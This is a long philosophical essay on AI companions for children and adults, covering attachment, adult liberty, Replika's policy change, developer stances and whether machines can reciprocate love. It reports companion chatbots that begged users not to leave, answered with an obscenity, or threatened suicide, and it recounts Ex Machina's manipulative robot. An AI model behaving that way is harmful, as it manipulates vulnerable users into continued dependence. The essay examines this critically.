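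Some evidence supports the worry about parents. Borenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults followed a robot guide in an emergency even though it had guided them badly before. Many said they thought the robot knew more than they did. Borenstein and colleagues fear that parents might defer to a robot in the same way about a child's well-being.

People also display care they don't feel. Evers and Farisco, in *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children's Brain Development*, mention the "emotional labour" of tired carers who keep smiling. A nursery worker with a headache smiles at the boy's twentieth drawing of a truck. Her smile misleads him about her mood, but she would still run to him if he fell. It is worse when a talking bear says "I love you", because that misleads him about whether he matters to it at all.

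A company could avoid much of this deception by limiting its toy bear to prompts like "Maya looks sad", and the bear could add that toys don't get sad. The deception argument therefore counts against certain things a toy might say. It rules out all AI companions only if small children would believe the toy felt affection for them whatever it said.

### Attachment

Sharkey and Sharkey's main worry is about attachment, the early bond with carers that Bowlby studied.

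1. A small child becomes securely attached to carers who notice what she needs and respond suitably.
2. That security helps her to understand other people's feelings and care about them.
3. An AI companion responds quickly and appealingly without understanding what she needs, and its maker profits if she keeps using it.
4. So the companion may draw her time and trust away from her carers, and leave her less secure and less able to care about others.

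A child may cry the same way over a lost toy as over being hit. A machine can detect the tears and say something cheerful, but a good carer works out the cause. Sharkey and Sharkey also describe how a mother's face mirrors her baby's distress, which helps the baby form an idea of her own emotions and, later, empathise with other people. If that is right, a baby who spends most of her time with something that mirrors her emotions poorly could miss an early step towards kindness.

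When they wrote, one of the most advanced childcare robots got out of difficult conversations by making jokes or dancing. A current chatbot could ask the girl why she is crying and give a sensible reply. That narrows the gap for a four-year-old who can explain herself, but much less for a baby. Even with the four-year-old, the chatbot won't know that her parents had a row last night unless it heard them.

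The evidence for the argument is indirect. Sharkey and Sharkey rely partly on studies of human childcare. In one, three- to five-year-olds with an attentive carer had about the same levels of the stress hormone cortisol as children at home with their mothers, while children in groups that got less attention had higher levels. Inattentive human care is not the same as robot care but, as they say, it would be unethical to test long-term robot care on children.

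They were also criticizing a robot nanny that might look after a child for most of the day. They doubt that a couple of hours a day with a robot would do more harm than television, if adults are careful about what they let the robot do.

Children normally have several attachments, and a bond with a toy needn't weaken the others. A girl who loves her grandmother and her blanket doesn't love her father any less. But an AI toy differs from a blanket because it competes for conversation and a company controls it. Brookings points out that such a friend could disappear overnight if the company shut down.

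Sharkey and Sharkey kept some online customer reviews of a Hello Kitty robot, including one from a mother delighted that her son "hardly even talks to me at all". They couldn't authenticate the reviews, and this one reads like a joke. But it describes what the critics fear, a toy that suits the parent and the company so well that neither has a reason to limit its use.

### Children whose carers are absent or cruel

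In all four arguments, the alternative to the machine is reasonably good people, but some children don't have such people in their lives. Evers and Farisco write that a neutral robot would arguably be preferable to a violent carer.

Research on extreme neglect gives this case some support. Sharkey and Sharkey discuss Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1950s, in which baby monkeys grew up with artificial mothers. Those with a soft cloth mother clung to it and explored more bravely when it was there, but they still grew up rocking themselves and behaving oddly with other monkeys. Monkeys that grew up with dogs did better. Sharkey and Sharkey conclude that a robot might be better than nothing in horrific conditions, such as those in Romania's orphanages, but only as a last resort.

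Better care from people is usually possible. In Romania, researchers randomly assigned some children to foster families and left others in institutions, and the fostered children did better intellectually. If a government can fund only one or the other, this is a reason to spend the money on foster parents. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that "better than nothing" could become an excuse for buying robots where children need more staff. Evers and Farisco imagine a state replacing good nurseries with robots at home because they are cheaper.

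A robot does not remove a cruel father from the house either. A boy might tell his bear that his father hits him, believing that the bear will keep the secret. Sharkey and Sharkey ask what happens if the machine tells his parents before the authorities find out. A toy for such children would need a safe way to reach an adult outside the home, which would matter more than its kindness.

The argument from poor care is more convincing when the problem is an ordinary shortage of care. Evers and Farisco report that nurseries in Italy have places for at most 28% of young children, and suggest that robots could give mothers there time to work or study. A mother who gets an hour's rest may be more patient afterwards, though nobody seems to have measured this.

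### Therapy

Some autistic children have plenty of loving people around them and still find people hard to deal with. Designers built KASPAR, a robot the size of a young child, to encourage autistic children to interact with other people. Researchers used another robot, Keepon, in a two-year study with 25 infants and toddlers who had autism, Down's syndrome or other developmental disorders. Borenstein and colleagues describe the aims of this work more than its results, so their account doesn't establish that the robots made anyone kinder.

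Pearson and Borenstein (2013), in *The Intervention of Robot Caregivers and the Cultivation of Children's Capability*, consider whether robots could also give children with cognitive and physical impairments more chances to play. They argue that play matters partly because other abilities depend on it. A child who can't hold a toy may get less of the practice with other children that is valuable according to the friction argument.

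People usually remain closely involved when robots are used to help children. Darling's *How Robots Can Help Kids Develop Social Skills* describes the Huggable, a robotic blue teddy bear for children in hospital. A person controlled it remotely, and it worked alongside a member of staff. Children had a better social and emotional experience with the bear. Borenstein and colleagues ask whether deception is always wrong if it serves a therapeutic purpose, and the case of a frightened child in hospital is a good reason to think it isn't.

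### Who wants no AI companions, and who wants no replacement

Most of these critics hold the weak version. Sharkey and Sharkey oppose robots as nannies but have no ethical objection to them as toys or in therapy. Suskind thinks technology should supplement human interaction and never replace it, although she is wary of social toys designed purely for entertainment. Evers and Farisco would judge a robot by the type of care it gives, the context and how much of the care it takes over. They welcome a robot that sings lullabies but become concerned as it comes close to replacing human care completely. Grindal wants design standards, such as making clear that a toy is not human.

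According to Skolporten's *Should children form emotional bonds with robots?*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle fears that children without real human relationships may grow up "without the equipment for empathic connection". She objects to robots designed to form emotional bonds, but her warning is about children who lack people, so it fits the weak version best.

The essay in Comment comes closest to the strong version of this case. It expresses doubt that smart toys could have a productive role in developing a child's imagination, and it predicts that toys sold as a supplement to parents will end up replacing them. Brookings says its goal isn't to ban innovation, but it reports favourably on the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would ban companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18.

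The friction and attachment arguments support the weak version well, because the harm they describe grows as a child spends more time with a machine instead of with people. They don't show that a few minutes a day with a talking bear would harm a child who has attentive parents and friends. To defend the strong version, a critic also has to argue either that a little use will grow into more or that parents shouldn't take the risk while so little is known.

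Caution is reasonable. Suskind notes that rigorous studies take years and that effects on development can take even longer to appear, and by then today's toddlers will be at school. A small child can't consent to the experiment, which might also limit what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called her right to an open future. Most families would lose little by waiting, since children already have dolls, books and other children to play with. A family whose autistic son talks more easily after an hour with a robot would lose much more, so even a strict rule for early childhood should make an exception for supervised therapy.

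## The case for adults' freedom to choose artificial partners

Adults can accept risks that small children can't, including the risk of loving something that can't love them back. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a competent adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. Under this harm principle, a man who exchanges affectionate messages with a chatbot every evening should be free to continue unless he harms somebody else, even if the habit does him no good.

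His sister may find the relationship sad or disgusting. Mill didn't count such feelings as harm, because if they counted, people could lose any freedom their neighbours disliked. She may still tell her brother he is making a mistake, and Mill thought people should offer such advice more often than politeness allowed.

Mill believed that adults usually know their own feelings and circumstances better than anyone else does, and that a society learns from letting people try unusual ways of living. Unlike a legislator, the brother knows what his evenings were like before the chatbot. If he is lonelier after five years, other people can learn from that too.

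The harm principle is a better defense of people who use artificial partners than of the companies that sell them. Mill held that society must tolerate gambling, but he couldn't decide whether a person should be free to keep a gambling house, since the owner profits from encouraging other people to gamble. A company that sells artificial girlfriends is in a similar position. A government could consistently leave its customers alone while regulating how the company profits from their affection.

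### People with few other options

Some people find it very hard to form relationships with other people because of shyness, disability or bad experiences. Borenstein and Arkin suggest that a companion robot could support their autonomy by giving them another kind of relationship to choose.

New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* describes a 30-year-old woman in San Diego who left her boyfriend within two months of downloading Replika. She said she had been through sexual abuse and a lifetime of toxic relationships, and that her AI partner had helped her break free of them. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people about their AI companions. Six described past trauma, such as the loss of someone they loved, and eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD. Lee and colleagues recruited through TikTok and online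 groups for people with AI companions, so the interviews show why some people value these relationships but not how most users fare.

Danaher, Earp and Sandberg's *Should we campaign against sex robots?* makes a similar argument about sex, which some disabled people have little chance of having with another person. Many people seem to find this persuasive. For *Are We Ready for Sex Robots?*, Scheutz and Arnold asked 100 US adults to rate possible uses of sex robots from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Use by disabled people averaged 5.95 (6.46 among men and 5.28 among women). Even the philosopher Jeanne Proust, who strongly criticises artificial partners in *Cyber-Intimacies* on the Blog of the APA, accepts that they might benefit people with limited mobility, social anxiety or past trauma.

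But the argument that artificial partners widen people's options works only if the other options stay open, and a new option can make the old ones worse. Suppose a care home gives a disabled resident a chatbot girlfriend, then stops driving him to the pub on Fridays on the grounds that he now has company. He would lose his best chance of meeting a human girlfriend.

### Past mistakes about love

English law made all sex between men a crime until 1967, the same year the US Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on interracial marriage. Many supporters of these laws were certain that such relationships were unnatural and would damage society. People who are equally certain that nobody should love a chatbot have reason to doubt themselves.

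David Levy, a British chess master and computer scientist, predicted in *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007) that love with robots would be normal by about 2050. Borenstein and Arkin accept his claim that people will fall in love with robots, given how strongly people already bond with pets and other non-human things. Levy also expected practical benefits, such as helping people with sexual anxieties. He compared buying a sex robot to paying a prostitute, which some clients prefer to a relationship because it has fewer complications.

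Borenstein and Arkin think people with robot partners will face stigma and might even fear for their safety. Proust agrees that stigma can harm them, but she worries about such relationships becoming normal.

The comparison with gay couples has limits. The law punished two men in love who could both say what they wanted, whereas only the user and the company that supplies the chatbot would lose anything from a ban on artificial partners. Societies have also made the opposite mistake of tolerating too much. English courts didn't clearly recognise rape within marriage as a crime until 1991. This history is a good reason to distrust disgust, but we can't infer from it which new relationships are harmless.

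Danaher and colleagues rely less on history. They argue that a liberal society should not ban a new technology, especially one for personal use, unless those who want the ban make a very strong case for it. They also list possible benefits that critics tend to leave out. Sex robots could give pleasure, help couples whose sex drives differ, and let people who prefer machines express that preference. These arguments don't depend on whether a machine can be a real partner, since people are free to want things that philosophers consider inferior.

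### What the builders owe

Borenstein and Arkin expect customers and market forces to bring about intimate robots, and they leave open whether such robots should exist. They argue that whoever builds the robots must prevent harm and study the effects before the robots become widespread. For example, they want to know whether people who love a robot gain the same benefits as human couples, and whether those people become less tolerant of others' failings.

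They also think such a robot could erode its owner's autonomy. They wonder how a relationship with a partner that presumably won't leave her would affect her mental and social development. She may also believe that the robot cares about her, and its designers may have worked hard to make her believe it. This deception is the more serious problem for autonomy, because she can't properly choose a relationship if she misunderstands what it is. If she knows the robot could never leave her and prefers it for that reason, she is still making her own choice, even if others think it unwise.

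Their advice to do the research first came too late for chatbots, which millions of people were using before anyone had studied the long-term effects. Some effects can't appear until people have lived with artificial partners for years. Danaher has suggested treating the development of sex robots as a social experiment, with ethical standards like those for medical experiments. For chatbots, this might mean releasing romantic features to a limited group of adults, following them for a year or two and publishing the results.

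### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

In early February 2023, Replika's chatbots stopped having sexual conversations. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) describes Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver who had "married" a Replika called Lily Rose. He was devastated when she began answering his advances with "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Another user, whose wife had approved of his Replika, said it felt as if the company had lobotomised the chatbot.

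According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), roughly half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their AI companions. Longreads reports that some users were so distressed that moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide prevention resources.

The same month, Italy's data protection authority had ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Tong that the order had nothing to do with the change and that she wanted to set safety standards. Replika did lack proper age checks, and Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* mentions complaints that the chatbots came on too strong and even became abusive.

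Kuyda also said that the company had never promised adult content. But its former head of AI told Tong that sexual role-play was part of the business model, which Kuyda disputed. Vice reported that advertisements for yearly subscriptions had prominently featured "spicy selfies". Users paid $69.99 a year to make their Replika a romantic partner. In March the company let anyone who had joined before 1 February switch back to the old version. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports that Kuyda acknowledged the change had been "incredibly hurtful" for many of them.

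The company had good reason to protect children and people who didn't want sexual messages. Age checks would have helped the children, and leaving sexual messages off until an adult asked for them would have helped the others. Neither measure required taking anything away from Butterworth. If the company did so for his own good, this was hard paternalism, since he knew that Lily Rose was software and wanted to go on.

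Nothing in Mill obliges a company to keep selling erotica. Replika wronged its adult users mainly by the way it stopped. It had charged them for romance and then changed their partners without warning. The chatbot's new reply also made the company's decision sound like a personal rejection.

The episode also exposes a weakness in the liberal case. Butterworth freely chose Lily Rose but had no say in how she changed. Lee and colleagues found that people with AI companions experienced companies' changes as more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. Some tried to move their companions to another company's chatbot. A company can also fail. Antena 3's *„Tremuram, plângeam, respiram greu* reports that when Character.AI, a popular companion service, filed for bankruptcy in mid-October 2026, many users feared losing characters they loved. Anyone who defends the freedom to choose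 such partners should also want companies to give notice of major changes and, where possible, let users keep the old version.

### What the main developers allow in late 2026

The large AI companies disagree about romance and sex between adults and chatbots.

Nolan's *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, to "treat adult users like adults". He said that OpenAI was not the world's "elected moral police". The company postponed the feature, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), some staff worried about unhealthy attachments and access by minors, while investors saw large risks for little profit. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexual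 chats and emotional attachment before deciding, which is close to what Borenstein and Arkin asked of builders. In early September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called AI romance "a terrible use of AI" in October 2026 and said people should not do it (Shibu, 2026, *Anthropic President Says This Is ‘a Terrible Use of AI.’*). She added that Anthropic's chatbot Claude can never be someone's partner. Some users disagree, including a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts whom Tait (2026) interviewed for *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*. She began using AI for tasks such as counting the calories in her dogs' food, and in November 2025 she and a customised Claude named Theodore declared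 their love. Mill would not have objected to Amodei's advice, because it leaves this woman free to ignore it.

Elon Musk's company xAI is more permissive. NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora* notes that xAI's chatbot, Grok, offers animated characters and sexual conversation. People have also used Grok to make sexual images of real women without their consent. These uses are very different under the harm principle, because the images have victims and a private conversation with a cartoon character usually doesn't. Meta has allowed its chatbots to engage in romantic role-play, and Brown (2025) notes that the company has faced criticism for how graphic the role-play could become.

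Adults refused by one company can look elsewhere, but a law may leave them no alternative. In *China bans romantic relationships with AI companions*, Hutchinson (2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Chinese rules of July 2026 forbid users from having intimate emotional interactions with chatbots. If that summary is accurate, the rules restrict competent adults in the way Mill opposed.

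### Whether loneliness or addiction undermines the choice

Loneliness alone does not make adults incapable of freely choosing an artificial partner. It also leads people to marry, join churches and get dogs, and few would call them incompetent for that. Critics who accept the harm principle can still object that a desperately lonely person may accept whatever is available, and so does not choose freely. But a lonely widow who knows she is talking to software, and has considered other ways to spend her evenings, can freely choose an artificial partner.

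Addiction is a better objection, because an addict may want to stop and be unable to. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a married Dane in his fifties who tried to leave an AI character called Quinn. The chatbot sent pleas to keep her, and when he asked whether staying was healthy, it replied with a dismissive obscenity. He knew software had generated the messages, but part of him felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay.

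The same article covers two preprints. Researchers at the University of Washington examined 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, and documented companions that pleaded for affection and one that threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. A team led by Carnegie Mellon University analysed 2,782 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people who had struggled to give up their companions. These studies show that the problem exists, but they can't show how common it is, since the Carnegie Mellon team interviewed only people who had it.

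Mill said that an official could seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man didn't want to fall into the river. A user who keeps trying to leave a chatbot is in a comparable position, and helping him leave would be soft paternalism. A law could reasonably bar companies from offering chatbots that beg or threaten suicide when a user says goodbye. This would protect the Dane without taking Theodore away from the woman in Massachusetts, who hasn't said she wants to leave.

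### Partners and children

Choosing an artificial partner can also hurt other people. IBTimes UK describes a woman from Seattle who sometimes spent six to eight hours a day chatting with fictional characters. She hid this from her boyfriend until he found the conversations on her laptop, and it contributed to their break-up.

Couples disagree about whether such a relationship is cheating, as Borenstein and Arkin expected. Butterworth's wife allowed his relationship because she didn't take it seriously. Five of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed had human partners, and all but one of those partners knew about the AI companion. Most Western countries don't punish ordinary adultery, so it would be odd to punish the artificial kind. The boyfriend in Seattle can still fairly complain about the secrecy.

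Mill argued that if a man drinks away the money his children need, society may punish him for failing his children, but not for drinking. The same principle should apply to a father who ignores his daughter every evening to talk to a chatbot.

Children may also use services meant for adults. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that Italy fined Replika's maker €5 million under European data protection law, partly over age verification. Age checks reduce adults' privacy somewhat, since adults may have to prove who they are before an intimate conversation. That seems acceptable if companies don't keep the identity documents.

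### The Campaign Against Sex Robots

The objection that such machines harm women in general comes mainly from Kathleen Richardson, a robot ethicist at De Montfort University who launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots with a colleague in 2015. She starts from Levy's comparison with prostitution. She argues that men who pay for sex treat women as things and ignore what they feel, and that robots built on that model would teach men to treat other people the same way. Richardson and Gildea (2017), in *Sex Robots*, add that women have only recently, and not yet everywhere, won the ability to enjoy sex as a shared experience in which a partner acknowledges their wishes.

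Some people hope robots would give men with violent fantasies a harmless outlet. Richardson replies that pornography and sex dolls have spread without reducing prostitution. This is weak evidence, because prostitution might have grown even more without them.

Danaher and colleagues object that the campaign never makes clear whether it wants a ban or only better robots. They also think Richardson's picture of prostitution is too bleak, citing evidence that only a minority of clients are violent and that some regular clients and sex workers respect each other. They argue that designers needn't follow Levy's model even if she is right about prostitution. They mention the sex robot Roxxxy, whose makers claimed to offer a "Frigid Farah" setting that resists the user's advances. A regulator could forbid that setting and require every robot to signal consent clearly. Sterri and Earp, in a chapter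 for *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, also favour regulation to reduce harm.

Campaign members have disputed this account of them. Inverse's *Anti-Sex Robot Activists Might Be Wrong About the Future* reports that two of them challenged Danaher at a public event and described sex robots as a symptom of a consumerist society. A rule about one robot's settings doesn't address this criticism of a whole culture. Danaher and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot that always signals consent might teach its owner to expect consent.

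Richardson's argument fits chatbots less well than sex robots. She pictures a man buying a female body, but 11 of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed were women, many of them with artificial boyfriends or husbands. The interviewees weren't a random sample, but they show that some customers are women.

Danaher and colleagues are right that Richardson hasn't justified a ban, but they don't show that her fear is mistaken. They admit it is too early to say whether sex robots would make men more or less aggressive towards women. If research found that owning one made men more likely to mistreat women, Mill's harm principle would permit the state to restrict the robots.

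## The case that machines take from intimacy what makes it valuable

Someone can agree with Mill that nobody should stop Butterworth from loving his Replika, Lily Rose, and still think Butterworth is missing something. On this view, an intimate relationship has value beyond the feelings it produces, and an artificial partner supplies only the feelings.

In *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, Symons and Sanwoolu (2025) imagine a pill that removes the need for human company. A woman who took it would never feel lonely again, and her health might improve. If she then stopped seeing her friends, many people would still think she had lost something. Symons and Sanwoolu call comfort, fun and better health "detachable" goods, because in principle we can get them without a relationship.

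Deception can also make someone feel loved without being loved. A woman who never finds out that her husband only pretends to love her may be as happy as a woman whose husband does love her. Anyone who would rather be the second woman cares about more than how love feels.

Symons and Sanwoolu attribute the extra value to special obligations. When a girl forgets her lunch, her father takes it to her at school, although other children may be hungry too. If he divided the lunch equally among all the children, she could fairly feel neglected. They think such obligations partly make the relationship what it is, since someone who never favoured you over a stranger would hardly be your friend.

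### Reciprocity

The most familiar objection to artificial partners is that they don't care about anyone. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, whose views Sventek describes in *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, defines an ideal friendship as an enjoyable, close relationship between people who share activities and care about each other for their own sake. She thinks today's chatbots can't be ideal friends because they can't care about us. Heesen (2026), in *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective*, adds that chatbots exploit the expectations we bring to conversation, such as that a speaker means what she says. A chatbot that tells a man it missed him has calculated a likely reply without having missed him.

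In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) accept this but think the other half of the problem gets too little attention. Even if Butterworth didn't mind getting no love from Lily Rose, he couldn't be a friend to her. A friend wants what is good for you, for your own sake. A vet who treats animals well only for the money doesn't care about them in this way.

Caring about something for its own sake makes sense only if it has a good of its own. Lott and Hasselberger argue that a chatbot, like a car, has no good of its own, and they contrast the car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car and cyanide is bad for a camel, but a car runs well or badly only in relation to what people want from it. A camel eats, drinks and breathes to keep itself alive, whether or not anyone wants to ride it.

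Lott and Hasselberger give the same answer to people who compare robots with pets. The roboticist Kate Darling points out that we can care for things that don't care back, and the bioethicist Nancy Jecker defends an "e-friendship" in which only the person feels affection. Lott and Hasselberger reply that a dog, unlike a robot, has a good of its own, so its owner can walk it in the rain for the dog's sake.

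Suppose Butterworth wants to do something for Lily Rose. He could report a bug, which would help the software run as the company intended, or steer the conversation so that her character sounded happier. Lott and Hasselberger show that these two aims can conflict by imagining a chatbot called Lamentbot. It plays a person in despair for therapists to practise on, so the software works best when the character is miserable. Neither the software nor the character gives Butterworth anybody to look after. He can wish Lily Rose well as a reader wishes a character in a novel well, but nobody's life goes better if the wish comes true.

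Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, reject the view that friends must have feelings for each other. They define friendship as requiring mostly rewarding interactions and positive intentions on both sides, and they count a system as having intentions if it functions as though it did. Some chatbots would qualify under this definition. The definition settles how to use the word "friend," but a chatbot that meets it still doesn't give its user what Tiberius thinks is missing, which is someone who needs them.

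### The freedom to leave

The philosopher Dylan Evans has argued that people want a lover who keeps choosing them. Weijers (2025) observes in *Captive friends* that most AI companions can't end the relationship, but doesn't think this rules out friendship. In Jean-Paul Sartre's play *No Exit*, three people are shut in a room together forever and torment one another. Weijers thinks they would be friends if they enjoyed each other's company and wished each other well, even though they couldn't leave.

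He seems right about friendship, since cellmates do become friends. Couples also loved each other in times and places where neither could get a divorce, although a wife's staying then proved little about her feelings. But a prisoner who can't leave his cell can still refuse to speak to his cellmate, and a wife who can't leave her husband can stop loving him. The freedom to withhold love seems more important than the freedom to leave. If an artificial partner always responds with affection because a company designed it to, it lacks both.

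Weijers still thinks captivity can be bad. A companion that puts up with anything may encourage its user to be abusive, which would make him a worse person and perhaps a worse partner to other people. He would require companies to let their companions end a relationship, particularly if the user is abusive or too young for the service. The companion should first warn the user and try to improve his behaviour, because a sudden ending could harm someone vulnerable. The user could then start again with a new companion, so the company would keep its customer.

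This might be a sensible rule about abuse, but it wouldn't give the user a partner who chooses him, because the company would have decided in advance what ends the relationship. He would also lose little when it ended, since he could start again the same evening.

A companion would be worse off if it could feel and choose. The Skeptic's *There are serious ethical implications to sexualising AI chatbots* argues that building a sentient being to serve one user's desires would be a form of grooming, because it would never have been free to consent. People don't exactly choose whom they fall in love with either, but the companion would have been designed to love a particular customer.

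### Attention that costs something

In the 2013 film *Her*, a lonely writer called Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system, and is shocked to learn that she is talking to more than 8,000 other people and says she loves over 600 of them. In Religion Unplugged's *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is*, Sanwoolu suggests that he is judging Samantha by human limits. A woman who spends Friday evening with you gives up whatever else she could have done, and that sacrifice gives her attention meaning. An AI companion gives up nothing, so Sanwoolu concludes that its attention means nothing. Replika advertises this lack of limits, promising a companion that is "always here to listen and talk, always on your side".

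But what someone gives up to see a friend may matter mainly as evidence that he cares. A retired man with nothing else to do on Fridays can love the friend he visits as much as a busy man does. The busy man's friend learns more from the visit, because the busy man had to choose it over something else. If so, limits matter because they show that somebody cares, and they add little where nobody does.

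That would explain why programming limits into a machine seems pointless. Symons and Sanwoolu consider a companion that can have only a few relationships at once, runs low on "emotional energy", forgets minor events and eventually dies. A company could also make Lily Rose unavailable on Tuesdays. Butterworth would miss her, but she still wouldn't be giving up anything to be with him on Wednesday.

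Symons and Sanwoolu give a different reason for thinking such limits wouldn't be enough. They imagine Parentbot, an AI parent to thousands of children, each of whom it treats as its favourite. When the children compete for something only one can have, Parentbot can't favour them all, and if it arranges a fair result, none of them is special. A human parent has to judge how far to favour her own child. She might help with a college application, for example, but not bribe anyone. Symons and Sanwoolu argue that current AI can't make such judgements, because its training reduces every kind of value to a single score.

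This is the weakest part of their case. If each child has a separate copy of Parentbot, the copies may be no more compromised than two mothers whose children want the same college place. Training on a single score also doesn't show that the finished system can consider only one kind of reason. Evolution shaped humans largely by how many descendants they left, yet they still weigh love against fairness. A current chatbot can discuss the college case quite sensibly, but it has no child of its own at stake, which brings the argument back to reciprocity.

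### If it behaves like love

Danaher, who also argues against banning sex robots, rejects the claim that robots can't reciprocate. He defends ethical behaviourism, the view that behaviour is sufficient evidence for the moral status of a relationship, in *Ethical Behaviourism and the Moral Risks of Human-Robot Relationships* (2021), a post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. On this view, if something looks and behaves like a duck, we ought to treat it as morally equivalent to a duck.

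Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* sets out the reasoning:

1. We can't look directly into other people's minds.
2. So we judge whether a friend's affection is mutual and authentic by how consistently he behaves like a friend.
3. A robot could behave just as consistently.
4. It would be arbitrary to demand more evidence from the robot than from the friend.

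A husband believes that his wife loves him because she sat up with him when he was ill and forgave him when he was unbearable, not because he has observed her feelings directly. If a machine did as much for twenty years, he might struggle to explain why the same behavior didn't count. *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (Danaher, 2019) concludes that robots could even be "virtue friends", the highest kind of friend in Aristotle's account.

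Nyholm, Danaher and Earp, in *The technological future of love*, recall the film *Ex Machina*, in which the robot Ava convinces a young man called Caleb that she is conscious and has romantic feelings for him. She is manipulating him so that she can escape. A behaviourist can fairly reply that Ava gives herself away when she abandons Caleb, so better behavioural evidence corrects his earlier mistake. But Caleb wanted to know whether Ava loved him, and her behaviour was only his evidence for that, so other evidence can bear on the question too.

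We know a good deal about today's chatbots besides what they say. Companies train them to write like people and can make the same software affectionate or cold by changing its instructions. This explains the affectionate messages without supposing that a chatbot feels anything, though it doesn't prove that it feels nothing. A husband has no comparable explanation of his wife's kindness, so it isn't arbitrary to ask for more evidence of feeling from a chatbot than from a wife.

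Existing companions also perform poorly by Danaher's own standard, which requires consistent behaviour. Lily Rose stopped behaving affectionately when the company changed her software. Ethical behaviourism is a good reason not to rule out that a machine could love someone, but a much weaker reason to believe that Lily Rose did.

### An apology written by a chatbot

When a chatbot acts as a go-between, both partners are human. They can care about each other, they can leave, and their time is limited. The worry is that one partner lets the machine do something they should do themselves.

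Battisti (2025), in *Second‑Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, imagines that Jamie has quarrelled with Kia, pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, and checks the replies it suggests before sending them. The replies are better than Jamie could have written, they express what Jamie means, and they end the quarrel. Many people would still feel that Jamie had done something wrong.

Battisti considers three explanations and finds each incomplete. Jamie may have hidden the use of ChatGPT, but Kia might be unhappy even if she had known. Jamie may have been lazy, but some people apologise well with little effort and nobody blames them. Jamie may not care enough about the relationship, but an insecure partner might turn to ChatGPT because the relationship matters so much.

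His own explanation is that Jamie's messages lack second-person authenticity. An action has this quality if it meets two conditions:

- The person performs the action himself, including the thinking and feeling needed to bring it about.
- The action is consistent with the character he has shown his partner over the course of the relationship.

It is "second-person" because the partner assesses it from what she has seen of him, without needing a theory of his true self. He can also change, as when a shy man takes acting classes and gradually becomes more outgoing.

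Battisti then distinguishes duties that someone else can fulfil from duties that a person must fulfil himself. If a man has promised to mow the lawn and does it badly, he can pay a gardener, because his partner only wants the lawn mown. If her sister has died and he is bad at comforting people, he can't fulfil his duty by paying a psychologist, because she wants comfort from him. Battisti calls the second kind of duty authenticity-based and includes apologies in it.

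Suppose Mark gets a laugh at a dinner party by describing how his wife Julie lost her job. The next morning he messages her to say that he saw her face fall, that he used the worst week of her year to amuse his friends, and that he is ashamed. She forgives him. A month later she finds the chat in which he asked ChatGPT for "a sincere apology to my wife, she's upset about a joke".

If Mark never saw Julie's face fall, the message contained a lie, and she can object to that without any theory of authenticity. But even if every sentence was true, the chat shows only that he wanted her to stop being upset, whereas she had taken the message as a sign that he had thought about what the evening was like for her. He may have thought about it anyway, but she can no longer tell that from the message.

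Suppose Mark had written at the top of the message, "ChatGPT wrote this, but I agree with every word." He would have deceived nobody, but on Battisti's view he would still have failed to apologise properly, because he didn't go through the process an apology requires. Julie might accept the message, or she might ask him to say it in his own words, which would make sense only if she wants him to do the work of finding them.

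Battisti may be too strict about the order of events. Mark could realise what he had done for the first time when he read the draft, and his shame would be real even though a chatbot's sentence prompted it. If he then put the phone away and went to talk to her, the apology would be his own.

### Editing, coaching and writing with help

Battisti thinks the use of ChatGPT between partners is a matter of degree, and that it clearly fails when ChatGPT writes the whole message. He sees little wrong with correcting grammar, and translation could bring a couple closer if they don't share a first language. He also accepts coaching that helps someone understand their own feelings before talking to their partner, provided the coach asks questions, as the Socratic assistant did with Anna and her sister.

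Many requests fall in between. Mark might write the apology himself and ask ChatGPT to make it warmer. A useful test is what Julie would infer about him from the message. Correcting his spelling does no harm because it tells her little about his feelings, but she would learn a lot from the message's warmth, so a chatbot that adds warmth may mislead her more than one that corrects every comma. Coaching can mislead her in the same way if the chatbot starts telling Mark what to say ("tell her you saw her face").

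People have long had help with their letters. Scribes wrote for those who couldn't, and in 1741 the novelist Samuel Richardson published a book of model letters for other people to adapt. Greetings cards still supply affectionate verses. But a wife who gets a card knows that her husband didn't write the verse, and a scribe could write down what his customer wanted to say. A closer precedent for passing off a chatbot's words as one's own is Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), in which Roxane falls in love with a handsome soldier through letters that another man has written. Audiences can see that the two men have deceived her, even though no machine is involved.

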